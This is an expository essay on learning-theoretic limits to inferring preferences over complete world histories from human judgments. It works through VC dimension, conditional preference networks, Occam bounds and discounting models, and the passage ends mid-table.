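# Can preferences over entire world histories be learned from human data?

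## What a preference over world histories is, and what learning one requires

A preference over world histories ranks complete courses of events, including everything that happens along the way, whereas a preference over outcomes ranks only the end states. The distinction comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and it matters in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to what people value. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that follows human preferences will also follow human values. That assumption looks safer when preferences rank whole histories, because such rankings can reflect values about how things come about as easily as values about results.

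Learning such a ranking requires assumptions that the data do not contain. People can supply only a finite number of choices and judgments, while the world histories they might care about are practically endless, so a learner has to infer how they would rank the rest.

### Histories, utilities and rewards

Suppose that on Sunday Ana promises her neighbour that she will water his tomatoes on Wednesday. It rains on Wednesday night, so the tomatoes are healthy at the weekend whether or not she watered them. Someone who looked only at how things ended would have no reason to prefer either course of events. Ana prefers the one in which she watered them, because keeping her word matters to her. If she had promised nothing, she would not care whether she had watered them.

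Of the four possible histories, Ana prefers "promised and watered" to "promised and did not water", and she is indifferent between "no promise, watered" and "no promise, did not water".

A formal decision problem represents each history as a trajectory, which is a finite list of states and actions, (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T). A history utility is a function U that assigns a number to each whole trajectory, with higher numbers for better trajectories. U could assign Ana's four histories the values 1, 0, 1 and 1, or any other four numbers, because the definition doesn't require the values of similar histories to be related.

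Numbers carry more information than a bare ranking once chance enters. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the classical utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to lotteries over histories. The theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to declare them equally good.
- Transitivity: her preferences never run in a circle.
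- Independence: mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which she prefers.
- Continuity: for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to her.

If all four hold, there is a U whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does, and U is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Most work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses something narrower, a Markov reward R(s, a), which scores a single step from the current state and action alone. The value of a trajectory is the sum R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T), often with a discount on later terms. Ana's preferences do not fit this form. On Wednesday evening the state is the same in all four histories (dry soil, a full watering can), and the rain makes the later steps alike. Let w be the extra reward for watering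 in that state. Her preference in the week of the promise requires w > 0, but her indifference in the other week requires w = 0.

A reward function can account for a promise if the description of the state records it, but then someone has to know in advance that promises matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists promise-keeping among the values that reward functions cannot easily express unless the state description is carefully designed.

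### The encoding argument

History utilities can express Ana's concern, but they can also express a great deal that nobody would recognise as a concern. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, demonstrated this briefly in 2018. The simplest form of his argument is as follows.

1. Take any agent and write down its policy, the rule that fixes its next action after every possible history so far. The policy may be as pointless as one likes.
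2. Let the agent act in a world without chance. Policy and world together produce exactly one history; call it h*.
3. Define a utility function with U(h*) = 1 and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.
4. No policy can score more than 1, and the agent's own policy scores 1. Its behaviour therefore maximises U.

The argument doesn't rely on any property of the agent, so the conclusion holds for every agent. For worlds with chance, Shah's version gives each step a score of 1 if the action is the one the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. If a run can end early, an agent might deviate once to prolong the run and collect more points later, so the function must also give 0 to every step after the first deviation.

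AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches, and notes that others had made the observation before Shah. Shah was criticising an argument about advanced AI. The utility theorem seemed to imply that any sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals, because a system that did not maximise some utility would waste its own resources. The standard illustration is a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* points out that the customer looks foolish only if we assume he cares which pizza he ends up eating. If he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is getting what he wants for his money.

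Richard Ngo reached a related conclusion in 2019 by asking what preferences should be defined over. Some reasonable aims cannot be stated as preferences over momentary states. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and a single moment may not contain enough information to tell whether she succeeded. Preferences over trajectories can express this aim, but they also make any finite sequence of observed actions coherent, because some ranking of trajectories puts the observed sequence at the top. Ngo thought preferences over trajectories were the more plausible account of what people care about, but useless for testing whether an agent's behaviour is coherent.

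An obvious reply is that no real process would produce preferences like those in step 3, because training that grades an agent on its results will tend to weed out a preference for going in circles. That seems right, but the constraint then comes from the training. Another repair is to treat histories that nobody would ever distinguish, such as two runs that differ only in their pattern of twitches, as the same history, so that no utility function can single out one of them. This also works, by shrinking the set of utility functions under consideration.

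### From a curiosity to a defence

A familiar objection to giving an AI system a human utility function is that people contradict themselves, violate the axioms and so have no such function. Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* considers a system that infers an explicit, possibly history-dependent utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A comment on the essay answers the objection with the same kind of construction that undermines another argument about AI: if all possible sequences of actions can be ranked, there is a utility function for which the best sequence is optimal.

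Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make a similar argument for a practical programme. They propose to train a model on a user's feedback to score an agent's behaviour as the user would, and at the same time to train the agent to maximise that score. They hope this will address a whole class of safety problems at once, including side effects and resistance to shutdown. To justify this ambition, they offer what they call a "simple existence proof". Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies make the agent behave as intended, such as one that gives reward only while the agent's history belongs to H.

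Even step-by-step rewards, a narrower format, can represent any utility function over histories if each reward may depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step as the change in utility it brings about, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history so far and h·t is the same history with step t added. Summed over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the complete history, up to a constant. Bowling and colleagues call this trivial, and add that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward, because in general it requires remembering everything that has happened.

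Utilities over histories can express any complete ranking of a finite set of histories, but calling them "universal" needs a qualification, even as a claim about what they can express. A function that gives every history a number makes every pair of histories comparable, and people's values may not rank every pair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security and no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither and yet deny that the two are equally good. They cite experiments that find such gaps in real preferences.

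Leike and colleagues base the claim that a reward function can be learned on a separate assumption rather than on the existence proof. The assumption is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy", and they support it by noting that most people manage to learn what others want and that machine learning has done well on fuzzy concepts when it had enough labelled examples. The gap between proving that a reward function exists and learning one is even plainer in Shah's essay. It grants the learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the reactions of people placed in arbitrary simulated worlds with false memories of their lives so far, and so sets aside the practical difficulties of learning.

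### What the generality costs

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utilities over long sequences can capture values that Markov rewards miss, but argue that such utilities are harder to learn, because the gain comes "at a cost to both identifiability and tractability".

Identifiability concerns how far the evidence narrows down a person's utility function. Suppose a learner watches a person act and puts no constraint on the form of her utility function. A sensible function may explain what she did, but so does the U of step 3 above, a degenerate function that gives the value 1 to only the observed sequence. (The paper's example is a shopper buying fruit, discussed in a later case.) The construction that shows history utilities can represent anybody therefore also shows that, without further assumptions, the learner cannot infer from observed behaviour what that person would want in any other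 situation. According to the paper, Markov rewards already have this kind of ambiguity, and it gets worse without the Markov assumption.

Tractability concerns how much computation it takes to evaluate or maximise a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who values road networks more highly if they allow a round trip through all the towns below a certain cost. She can state this preference in a sentence, but to check whether a network satisfies it, she must solve a version of the travelling salesperson problem. Nobody knows a method for this that stays fast as the number of towns grows. Many utility functions are even harder to maximise.

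The paper considers storing preferences as a list of comparisons between whole trajectories of the universe, instead of as a function, and rejects this for two reasons. First, the list would be enormous. If Ana either waters or does not water on each of seven days, there are already 128 histories and 8,128 pairs to compare, before anything else in the world varies. Second, the list would give "little to no action guidance in novel choice situations", because an entry about one pair implies nothing about a missing pair unless transitivity connects them. The paper concludes that utility and reward functions have been useful in practice because engineers make them compact, and that any replacement should be compact too. The candidates it mentions include reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward.

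The reasoning about the degenerate function seems decisive to me within its scope, but the paper proves no general theorem about how much harder each additional degree of freedom makes learning. The paper describes its arguments as relatively brief and its aim as a research agenda. It leaves open how much greater generality would reduce learnability for the values people actually hold, and the effect probably differs from one kind of value to another.

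*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) makes a related complaint, that the economic tradition treats preferences as "atomic units with no internal structure". Economists can still predict markets this way, but it does not show how an old preference applies to a new situation. Sotala's example is American property law, which traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After aircraft arrived, Congress declared the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, partly because every transcontinental flight would otherwise expose its operator to countless trespass suits. On Sotala's reading, the narrower concept of ownership took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A learner that had stored only "ownership extends indefinitely upwards" could not have made that judgment, because it had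 no record of the rule's purpose. A complete ranking of world histories would have included those with aircraft, but the learner could not have inferred their ranks from the entries it had seen.

### The terms of the learning problem

In learning theory, a hypothesis class is the set of candidate models from which a learner chooses, such as all history utilities or all Markov rewards over these states. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. It may come from the boundaries of the class or from a ranking within it, such as one that puts simpler functions first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest favouring utility functions that a mind with limited computing power could use. Deep neural networks, the usual choice for reward models, have comparatively little built-in bias, and Leike and colleagues note that they tend to need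 a lot of data and to overfit, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new cases.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, for instance at least a 99 per cent chance of predicting 95 per cent of new comparisons correctly. It grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class is, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For preferences, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

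Suppose Ana has promised to water the tomatoes every day for a week, and consider the histories in which she does so on seven days, on four days and on none. There are three pairs to compare and, leaving ties aside, two possible answers for each, so there are 2³ = 8 patterns of answers. A learner that allows every ranking of the three histories has six rankings to choose from, and these produce six of the eight patterns. No ranking can produce the other two because they are circular, with seven days preferred to four, four to none and none to seven, or the reverse. The class of rankings can produce all four patterns of answers to any two of the comparisons but not all eight for the three together, so its VC dimension is 2.

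Now suppose the learner assumes that more watering is either always better or always worse. Only two rankings remain, the VC dimension drops to 1, and Ana's answer to one comparison settles the other two. The assumption makes this generalisation possible, but it may be wrong. If Ana thinks a half-kept promise is worse than one she drops at the start, her ranking is not in the class, and the learner cannot find it however much data it gets.

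The last term, identifiability, refers to whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one preference model or leave a set of models that fit equally well. Suppose that in each of a thousand weeks, Ana promised to water the tomatoes and did. She may care about keeping her word, or she may care about the tomatoes and would have watered them anyway. Another thousand such weeks would not help distinguish these explanations, but a week in which she made no promise might.

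### Three costs, and the cases that measure them

A preference model can therefore be hard to learn or use for three reasons. First, learning it may take many examples, which more data can supply. Second, the data may leave the person's preferences ambiguous. No amount of data of the same kind will remove this ambiguity, and a learner can reduce it only with another kind of evidence or an assumption about the person. Third, fitting the model, evaluating a history with it and finding the actions it recommends all take computation. Even a learner that has the right model may not have enough computation to use it.

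A preference can be easy to identify but hard to compute with, or the reverse. If a learner knows that someone has the road-network preference and that the cost threshold is one of two figures, one answer to a well-chosen question identifies the threshold, but each evaluation may still take impractically long. A Markov reward in a small world is easy to maximise, but it can remain ambiguous however long the learner observes the person's behaviour.

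The seven cases below are ordered roughly by how much structure the learner assumes and what kind of evidence it receives. The first is a world of ten events, small enough to count exactly how many judgments an unrestricted ranking needs. The second imposes the most common restriction, a sum over time, and shows how many fewer judgments are then needed and which values a sum cannot represent. The third, about a shopper, isolates ambiguity that more purchases of the same kind do not remove. The fourth covers experiments in which people compare whole trajectories, which test how far a richer kind of evidence helps. The fifth and sixth add structure for values that sums handle badly: a small memory, illustrated by promise-keeping, and explicit rules for a community's norms. The last is about language models, for which developers have tried both learned preference scores and written principles.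 Here the inductive bias is inside a large network and has to be found by experiment.

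## Counting the judgments needed to rank the histories of a ten-event world

Ten events may or may not happen in Ana's week. On Sunday she might promise to water her neighbour's tomatoes every day. On each of the next seven days she might water them. It might rain on Wednesday night, and the neighbour might come home early. Each history specifies which of these events happen, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. Real weeks contain far more events, but this world is small enough that we can count exactly how much a learner has to find out.

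### The information in a complete ranking

Leaving ties aside, a ranking is a list of the 1,024 histories from best to worst. There are 1,024! such lists (1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1), a number with 2,640 digits. Suppose a learner knows only that Ana has one of these rankings, and asks her yes/no questions to find out which. After q questions there are at most 2^q possible strings of answers. If the learner is to name the right ranking every time, each ranking must lead to a different string, so 2^q must be at least 1,024!. Taking logarithms gives

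q ≥ log₂(1,024!) ≈ 8,769.

The learner cannot guarantee success with fewer questions, however cleverly it chooses them. Merge sort, a standard method that orders small batches and then combines them, comes close to this minimum. It never needs more than 9,217 questions of the form "would you rather have this history or that one?". At ten seconds an answer, even the minimum would take Ana a little over 24 hours.

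With twenty events there are 1,048,576 histories, and the minimum rises to about 19.5 million answers. Giving them at the same pace would take more than six years without a break. Each new event doubles the number of histories and slightly more than doubles the number of answers needed.

### How many comparisons can be independent

A learner rarely needs the exact ranking. If it only has to predict most of Ana's comparisons, it can learn from a random sample of them, and the sample size depends on the VC dimension of its hypothesis class. The VC dimension was 2 for the rankings of three histories and is N − 1 for the rankings of N histories, as *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2010) states. The proof below follows an appendix to *Semantic Sort* (2013), a paper on how closely people judge words to be related.

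We can draw each history as a dot and each comparison as a line between two dots. Ana's answer to each comparison turns its line into an arrow from the better history to the worse.

1. Suppose the lines form no closed loop. Then the arrows cannot run in a circle, whichever way they point, so at least one history has no arrow pointing at it. Put that history at the top of the ranking, erase it along with its arrows, and repeat. The result is a ranking that agrees with every answer, so every pattern of answers is possible.
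2. Suppose some of the lines do form a loop. If the arrows all point the same way round it, the answers are circular, and no ranking produces them.
3. The dots start out as N separate clusters. A line that closes no loop joins two clusters into one, and this can happen only N − 1 times. A drawing without loops therefore has at most N − 1 lines, and joining all the dots in a chain reaches that number.

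In the ten-event world, the VC dimension is 1,023. If Ana compares the week she actually had with each of the other 1,023 possible weeks, her first 1,022 answers don't determine the last one, because whichever way she answers it, some ranking fits all her answers.

A learned ranking can also predict most comparisons correctly and still put many histories far from their proper positions. There are 523,776 pairs of histories. If the ranking gets 5 per cent of them wrong, the average history is between about 26 and 51 places from its proper position, according to an inequality that Ailon takes from Graham and Diaconis. To guarantee an error of only a few places by random sampling, the standard VC argument requires a sample that grows with the square of the number of histories, which amounts to asking about every pair. Ailon's algorithm uses earlier answers to choose its questions, and the number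 it needs grows only a little faster than the number of histories. This greatly reduces the questions needed to rank a fixed list, such as one of restaurants, but it helps less here because the number of histories doubles with each added event.

Ailon also allows for people who contradict themselves. Finding the ranking that conflicts with as few of a person's answers as possible is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance. Learning an unrestricted ranking can therefore require a lot of computation as well as many examples.

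Economists face a version of this problem when they infer preferences from choice experiments. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) consider an experimenter who offers a subject more and more choices between pairs of alternatives. They give conditions under which her estimate converges on his true preference, but she must first "somehow discipline the set of preferences being considered". Otherwise, any data would be consistent with the subject being indifferent between all the alternatives, since choosing one option does not show that he preferred it to the other.

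The conditions that Chambers and colleagues impose are fairly weak. Preferences must be continuous, meaning that a strict preference between two alternatives also holds between any alternatives close enough to them. They must also be "locally strict": whenever x is at least as good as y, some alternative near x must be strictly better than some alternative near y. This excludes wide regions of indifference. Both conditions depend on some alternatives being near others. Probabilities give a natural measure of nearness for lotteries, as quantities do for shopping baskets, but a bare list of 1,024 histories has no such measure. Two weeks that differ only in whether it rained on Wednesday night may therefore be at opposite ends of Ana's ranking.

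### Conditional preference networks

A learner can rank histories with fewer judgments if it uses the fact that they consist of events. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a compact format for this, the conditional preference network, which represents preferences that hold with all else equal but may depend on particular circumstances. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the common example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish.

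For each event, a network lists its parents, which are the other events on which the person's preference about it depends. Each event also has a table with a row for every combination of its parents happening or not, and each row records whether the person would rather the event happened or not. For Ana, Wednesday's watering has one parent, the promise, so its table has two rows. The row for a promise records that she prefers to water, and the row for no promise is blank because she does not care in that case.

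Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculate the VC dimension of networks with n events in which each event has at most k parents. They assume that dependence never runs in a circle, so that one can list the events with parents always ahead of the events that depend on them. They also restrict the evidence to "swaps", comparisons between two histories that differ in a single event. Under these assumptions the VC dimension is

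- n, if k = 0;
- at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1, for k in general;
- 2ⁿ − 1, if there is no limit on k.

The middle formula counts rows. With k = 2 and ten events, the first event on the list has no parents, so its table has one row. The second can have one parent, which gives two rows, and each of the other eight can have two parents, which gives four rows. The total is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35 rows. A person could fill in each row either way, regardless of the others, so if the learner asks one question per row, any pattern of answers is possible.

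Alanazi and colleagues derive the upper limit for unrestricted k from the same loop argument, because 2ⁿ comparisons among 2ⁿ histories must contain a loop. They also prove that blank rows like Ana's do not change the VC dimension.

| Parents allowed (k) | VC dimension for ten events | A preference that the limit excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Wanting to water on Wednesday only if she has promised |
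| 1 | at least 19 | Wanting to water on Wednesday only if she has promised and the neighbour is still away |
| 2 | at least 35 | The same, but only if she also watered on Tuesday |
| 9 (no limit) | 1,023 | Ranking a fully kept promise above an abandoned one, and an abandoned one above a half-kept one |

For k = 1 and k = 2, counting the possible networks gives an upper bound on the VC dimension. A class cannot produce more patterns of answers than it has members, so its VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. For k = 1, with no blank rows, each event has two possible tables without a parent and two for each of the nine possible parents, or 20 in total. There are therefore at most 20¹⁰ networks, and the VC dimension is at most 43. The same count for k = 2 gives at most 85. Even if the VC dimension is as high as these bounds allow, a learner that can assume few dependencies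 has a much easier problem than one that has to consider every ranking.

The last row of the table shows a preference that even "no limit" leaves out. Suppose Ana has promised and thinks a half-kept promise is the worst outcome. If she waters on the other six days, she wants to water on Wednesday too, but if she waters on none of them, she would rather not start. The same holds for every other day, so her preferences about the days depend on each other in a circle. Some networks that allow circles are inconsistent because they rank a history above itself. Banning circles excludes Ana's preference but doesn't lower the VC dimension, which is still 1,023, the same as for all rankings.

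Part of the saving at k = 0 comes from leaving most of the ranking open. A network without dependencies orders two histories only if one is at least as good as the other on every event. Ten answers, one for each event, fill in such a network and settle 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or 11 per cent. The network does not determine whether Ana would accept one missed watering in return for the neighbour's early return, because it has no weights for trading one event against another. A learner that needs those comparisons must obtain more information or assume more structure.

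### Finding the network

The results above rely on swaps, and Alanazi and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not cover comparisons between arbitrary pairs. They defend the restriction partly by arguing that people find swaps easier to judge. A shopper may be overwhelmed by a choice between two laptops that each have a feature the other lacks, but can readily say which she prefers if they differ in only one respect. Histories are harder to compare this way because changing one event can change others. If Ana fails to water on Monday, the neighbour may hear of it and come home early, so to judge the swap Ana would have to imagine a week in which she failed and everything else stayed the same.

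When swaps are available, learning can be quick. Alanazi and colleagues give a procedure for networks with at most one parent per event:

1. For each event, ask whether the person would prefer it to happen if all nine others happened, and again if none of them did.
2. If the two answers agree, the event has no parent. A single parent would have been present in one case and absent in the other.
3. If they disagree, find the parent by halving. Let about half of the other events happen and the rest not, ask again, and use the answer to tell which half contains the parent. Continue until one candidate remains.

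For ten events, their formula gives a maximum of about 50 questions. Each answer is useful because the learner's search is already limited to at most one parent.

Learning from arbitrary comparisons is much harder computationally. According to Alanazi and colleagues, *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, by Dimopoulos and colleagues, shows that once events may have two parents, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network agrees with a set of comparisons, even if the histories in each pair differ in no more than two events. It follows, on standard assumptions about computation, that no algorithm can learn such networks efficiently from arbitrary random comparisons, though an algorithm can do so from random swaps. The networks and their compact tables are the same in both cases, but with arbitrary comparisons the learner cannot trace an answer to a single row.

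Koriche and Zanuttini studied another way of questioning people, in which the learner proposes a complete network and, if it is wrong, receives one comparison that the network gets wrong. They showed that these corrections alone are not enough to learn such networks efficiently, but are enough if the learner can also ask about swaps of its own choosing. Alanazi and colleagues doubt that a real person could check a complete network.

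A learned network can also take a lot of computation to use. Alanazi and colleagues note that finding the best history in a network without cycles takes time proportional to the network's size. Deciding which of two histories is better may be much harder, because it can require searching for a chain of single-event improvements from one to the other. This problem is PSPACE-complete for networks in general, which most computer scientists believe makes it even harder than the standard NP-hard problems, but it is easy for networks with at most one parent per event.

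The study also considers a helpful teacher who knows the person's preferences and picks the examples. Surprisingly, with no limit on parents, the hardest networks to teach are those with no dependencies. To establish that Ana's view of Wednesday's watering depends on nothing else, the teacher must show her answer in all 512 combinations of the other events, because the learner can't rule out an exception in a combination it hasn't seen. Across ten events, that takes all 5,120 possible swaps. A network with as many dependencies as possible needs only 1,023. If the learner knows in advance that there are no dependencies, ten swaps are enough.

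### Favouring short descriptions

A sensible learner would presume that Ana's preferences about ten events are independent until it met an exception, rather than require 5,120 answers first. This suggests a strong reply to the argument from counting. A huge hypothesis class can be learnable, without excluding any ranking, if the learner tries hypotheses with short descriptions first.

Learning theory makes this precise with an Occam bound. The bound uses a language in which every preference model has a binary description and no description is the beginning of another. Let L be the length of a model's description in bits. Suppose some process draws m comparisons independently at random, and Ana answers them without mistakes. The learner wants to be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new comparisons from the same process, and to miss this target with probability at most δ.

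1. Take a model that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of comparisons. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all m answers is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
2. Give each model a share of the permitted risk, δ × 2^(−L), so that shorter descriptions get larger shares. Because no description is the beginning of another, the terms 2^(−L) add up to no more than 1, and the shares to no more than δ.
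3. The chance in step 1 is within the model's share if e^(−εm) ≤ δ × 2^(−L). Rearranging gives

m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If a learner finds an L-bit model that agrees with all the answers in this many examples, the model has the stated accuracy with the stated confidence. The formula does not include the size of the class.

At 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, learning a network without dependencies takes about 199 examples, because the network can be described in ten bits, one for each event. A network with at most one parent per event needs at most 44 bits, or about 670 examples. A ranking with no pattern needs about 8,769 bits, or about 121,600 examples, which is close to a quarter of all the pairs in the ten-event world.

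These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. For a network without dependencies, 51 random swaps cover all ten events with 95 per cent confidence, and ten well-chosen swaps cover them with certainty. The 121,600 is likewise far above the 9,217 questions merge sort needs to find the exact ranking, because merge sort chooses its comparisons. The bound is useful mainly for showing how the number of examples required for the guarantee grows with description length, by about 14 for each extra bit.

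The reply refutes one version of the argument. Being able to represent every ranking does not by itself make history utilities unlearnable, and the VC dimension of the full class does not determine how many examples a particular person's preferences require. A bias towards short descriptions also has an advantage over a strict limit. A learner restricted to k = 0 will never discover that Ana keeps promises, but one that only tries k = 0 first will move on when her answers contradict it.

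In the AI Impacts essay on coherence, Katja Grace accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function. She argues that coherence still matters if it makes some behaviours more probable than others, even if it excludes none.

Her argument relies on the difference between how an agent's behavior looks and what motivates it. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for five dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for seven, and then accepts a one-dollar discount for going only in the evenings. If the assistant wants both a good membership and to save money, and has weighed these inconsistently, it has reason to change, even though an observer could suppose it wanted exactly this sequence. Grace expects such changes to be modest. A creature that would trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than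 to develop a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue balls.

If Grace is right, someone trying to predict an agent's preferences can make progress without excluding any utility function. But she does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and observes that it has not made humans coherent. Her argument also depends on what the agent cares about at first. She expects AI systems to begin by caring about ordinary things such as money and points. This is a plausible claim about how people build them, but it does not follow from the utility theorem.

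### The choice of language

The Occam bound holds for any language the learner chooses before seeing the data, but the language determines which preferences have short descriptions, and only a few can. Because the terms 2^(−L) cannot add up to more than 1, at most 1,024 models can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer. In any language, fewer than one ranking in a million has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the 8,769 bits needed to pick it out from a list. A bias towards short descriptions therefore helps with Ana only if her ranking is among the few with short descriptions in the chosen language.

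The number of bits needed to describe a ranking depends on the language used. The networks can describe one in ten bits because someone divided the week into ten events and wrote one preference for each. If we instead numbered all 1,024! rankings, a ranking that follows a simple rule would take as many bits as one chosen at random.

Even the division into events is a choice. Suppose Ben also prefers to water if he has promised, but prefers not to if he hasn't, because he dislikes entering other people's gardens uninvited. If the events are "promised" and "watered", his preference about watering depends on the promise, so k = 0 excludes it. We can replace "watered" with "did what he had led his neighbour to expect", which happens if he waters after a promise or stays away without one. The four combinations of "promised" and the new event describe the same four histories, and Ben's preferences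 over them are unchanged. But he wants the new event to happen whether or not he has promised, so his preference about it needs only one row and no parent.

A well-known defence of simplicity as more objective than this rests on the fact that programs in any general-purpose programming language can be translated into any other. The shortest descriptions of a preference in two such languages therefore differ by no more than the length of a translator, which is the same for every preference. That difference becomes negligible with a great deal of data, but it may not in the ten-event world. A translator of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of program text, could add nearly 14,000 examples to the bound at 5 per cent error, many times the number that any of the small networks requires. The difference would matter less with twenty events and millions of answers, but a person cannot supply that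 many.

A better defence is that the learner can combine several languages, using a few bits at the start of each description to indicate which one follows. Two bits are enough to choose between four languages, and they add only about 28 examples to the bound. A learner could include networks with no parents, networks with one parent, networks over some other division into events, and the full list of rankings as a last resort. If Ana's ranking fits any of the first three, the learner learns it nearly as fast as if it had known which language to use. If her ranking fits none of them, the learner can still learn it, but needs about as many examples as it would with the full list alone.

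This seems to be the best form of the reply. It changes what the counting argument can show, because structure can be a bias that more data will overcome rather than a restriction that makes some preferences impossible to learn. But the 199 examples still depend on a ten-bit description that somebody had to supply, and the learner could not have got it from Ana's answers alone.

The bound also assumes that the learner can find a short description that fits the data. This is NP-hard for networks with two parents and arbitrary comparisons, and in a general-purpose programming language no algorithm finds the shortest description in every case. The bound covers only new comparisons drawn in the same way as the old ones, from a person who answers directly. If the examples all come from weeks when the neighbour was away, the learner can be 95 per cent accurate on such weeks and still be wrong about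 every week when he came home early. If the learner sees only behaviour, even unlimited data and a bias towards simplicity may not separate what the person wants from how she chooses, as the shopper's case will show.

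## What is saved and lost when a history's value is a sum over time

Most formal models of choice over time assume that a history's value is a weighted sum of what happens in each period. Suppose a researcher offers Ana pairs of payment plans. A plan x pays her x₁ in the first month, x₂ in the second and so on up to x_T, with negative amounts for costs. She values it at

D(1)x₁ + D(2)x₂ + … + D(T)x_T,

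where D(t) is the weight she gives to month t. The researcher knows the amounts and has to learn the weights.

Without some such assumption, no number of comparisons would guarantee accurate predictions. In the ten-event world, the VC dimension of unrestricted rankings was one less than the number of histories, but there are infinitely many payment plans. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) points out that the VC dimension of complete and transitive preferences is infinite even for a single payment. A researcher can write a questionnaire of any length without repeating an amount, and every possible set of answers to it will fit some ranking.

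### A separate weight for each month

Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, first assume only that the weights fall over time, so Ana would rather receive a given payment sooner. The VC dimension then lies between T − 1 and T + 1, or between 99 and 101 for 100 months.

The lower bound comes from a chain of T − 1 questions. Ana first chooses between €95 in month 1 and €100 in month 2, then between €95 in month 2 and €100 in month 3, and so on up to month T.

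1. Ana takes the earlier payment in month i if D(i+1) is at most 0.95 × D(i). She waits if D(i+1) is above that but still below D(i).
2. Pick any value for D(1) and any pattern of answers. Ana's answer to the first question gives a range for D(2), so pick a value in that range. Her next answer gives a range for D(3), and so on.
3. Every range lies below the previous weight, so the weights always fall. Some set of decreasing weights therefore fits each of the 2^(T−1) patterns.

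Basu and Echenique proved the upper bound. Ana's choice between x and y depends only on the difference x − y, which is a point in T-dimensional space. Her weights define a flat surface through that space, which separates the differences for which she chooses x from those for which she chooses y. Flat surfaces in T dimensions can split a set of points in every possible way only if the set has at most about T points.

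### A single discount rate

Economists usually assume a formula for the weights. The three most common are:

- Exponential discounting, D(t) = δᵗ. Each month of delay multiplies a payment's value by the same factor δ, between 0 and 1.
- Hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + αt). A day's delay matters a good deal between today and tomorrow, but very little between 365 and 366 days from now.
- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, D(1) = 1 and D(t) = βδᵗ⁻¹ afterwards. Everything that is not immediate loses value by a further factor β.

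If Ana discounts exponentially, each weight is δ times the one before, so in the chain of 99 questions she either takes the earlier payment every time or waits every time.

More complicated plans can reveal more. Suppose a plan costs €40 in month 1, pays €130 in month 2 and costs €100 in month 3. Ana accepts it if −40 + 130δ − 100δ² is at least zero, which means δ is between 0.5 and 0.8. If she is less patient, the initial cost puts her off, and if she is more patient, the final cost does. Chase and Prasad find the VC dimension by counting how many times such answers can change as δ increases.

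1. Replace each choice between x and y with a choice to accept or refuse the difference f = x − y. Ana accepts if f₁ + f₂δ + … + f_Tδᵀ⁻¹ is at least zero.
2. This is a polynomial in δ of degree at most T − 1, so it has at most T − 1 roots. As δ rises from 0 to 1, her answer can change at most T − 1 times.
3. For n comparisons there are at most n(T − 1) changes, and so at most n(T − 1) + 1 patterns of answers.
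4. If the n comparisons can produce every pattern, 2ⁿ must be no greater than n(T − 1) + 1.

With T = 100, nine comparisons pass this test, because 512 is less than 892. Ten fail it, because 1,024 is greater than 991. The VC dimension is therefore at most 9.

For the lower bound, Chase and Prasad list all 2ⁿ patterns of answers to n comparisons so that each pattern differs from the one before by a single answer. They then choose polynomials whose signs change in that order as δ rises. Any polynomial of degree T − 1 corresponds to some payment plan, so comparisons with these polynomials exist. This works whenever 2ⁿ is at most T − 1, so the VC dimension is at least 6 for 100 months.

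The same bounds hold for hyperbolic discounting, because multiplying out the denominators leaves a polynomial in α of the same degree.

| Months | VC dimension, any decreasing weights | VC dimension, exponential or hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
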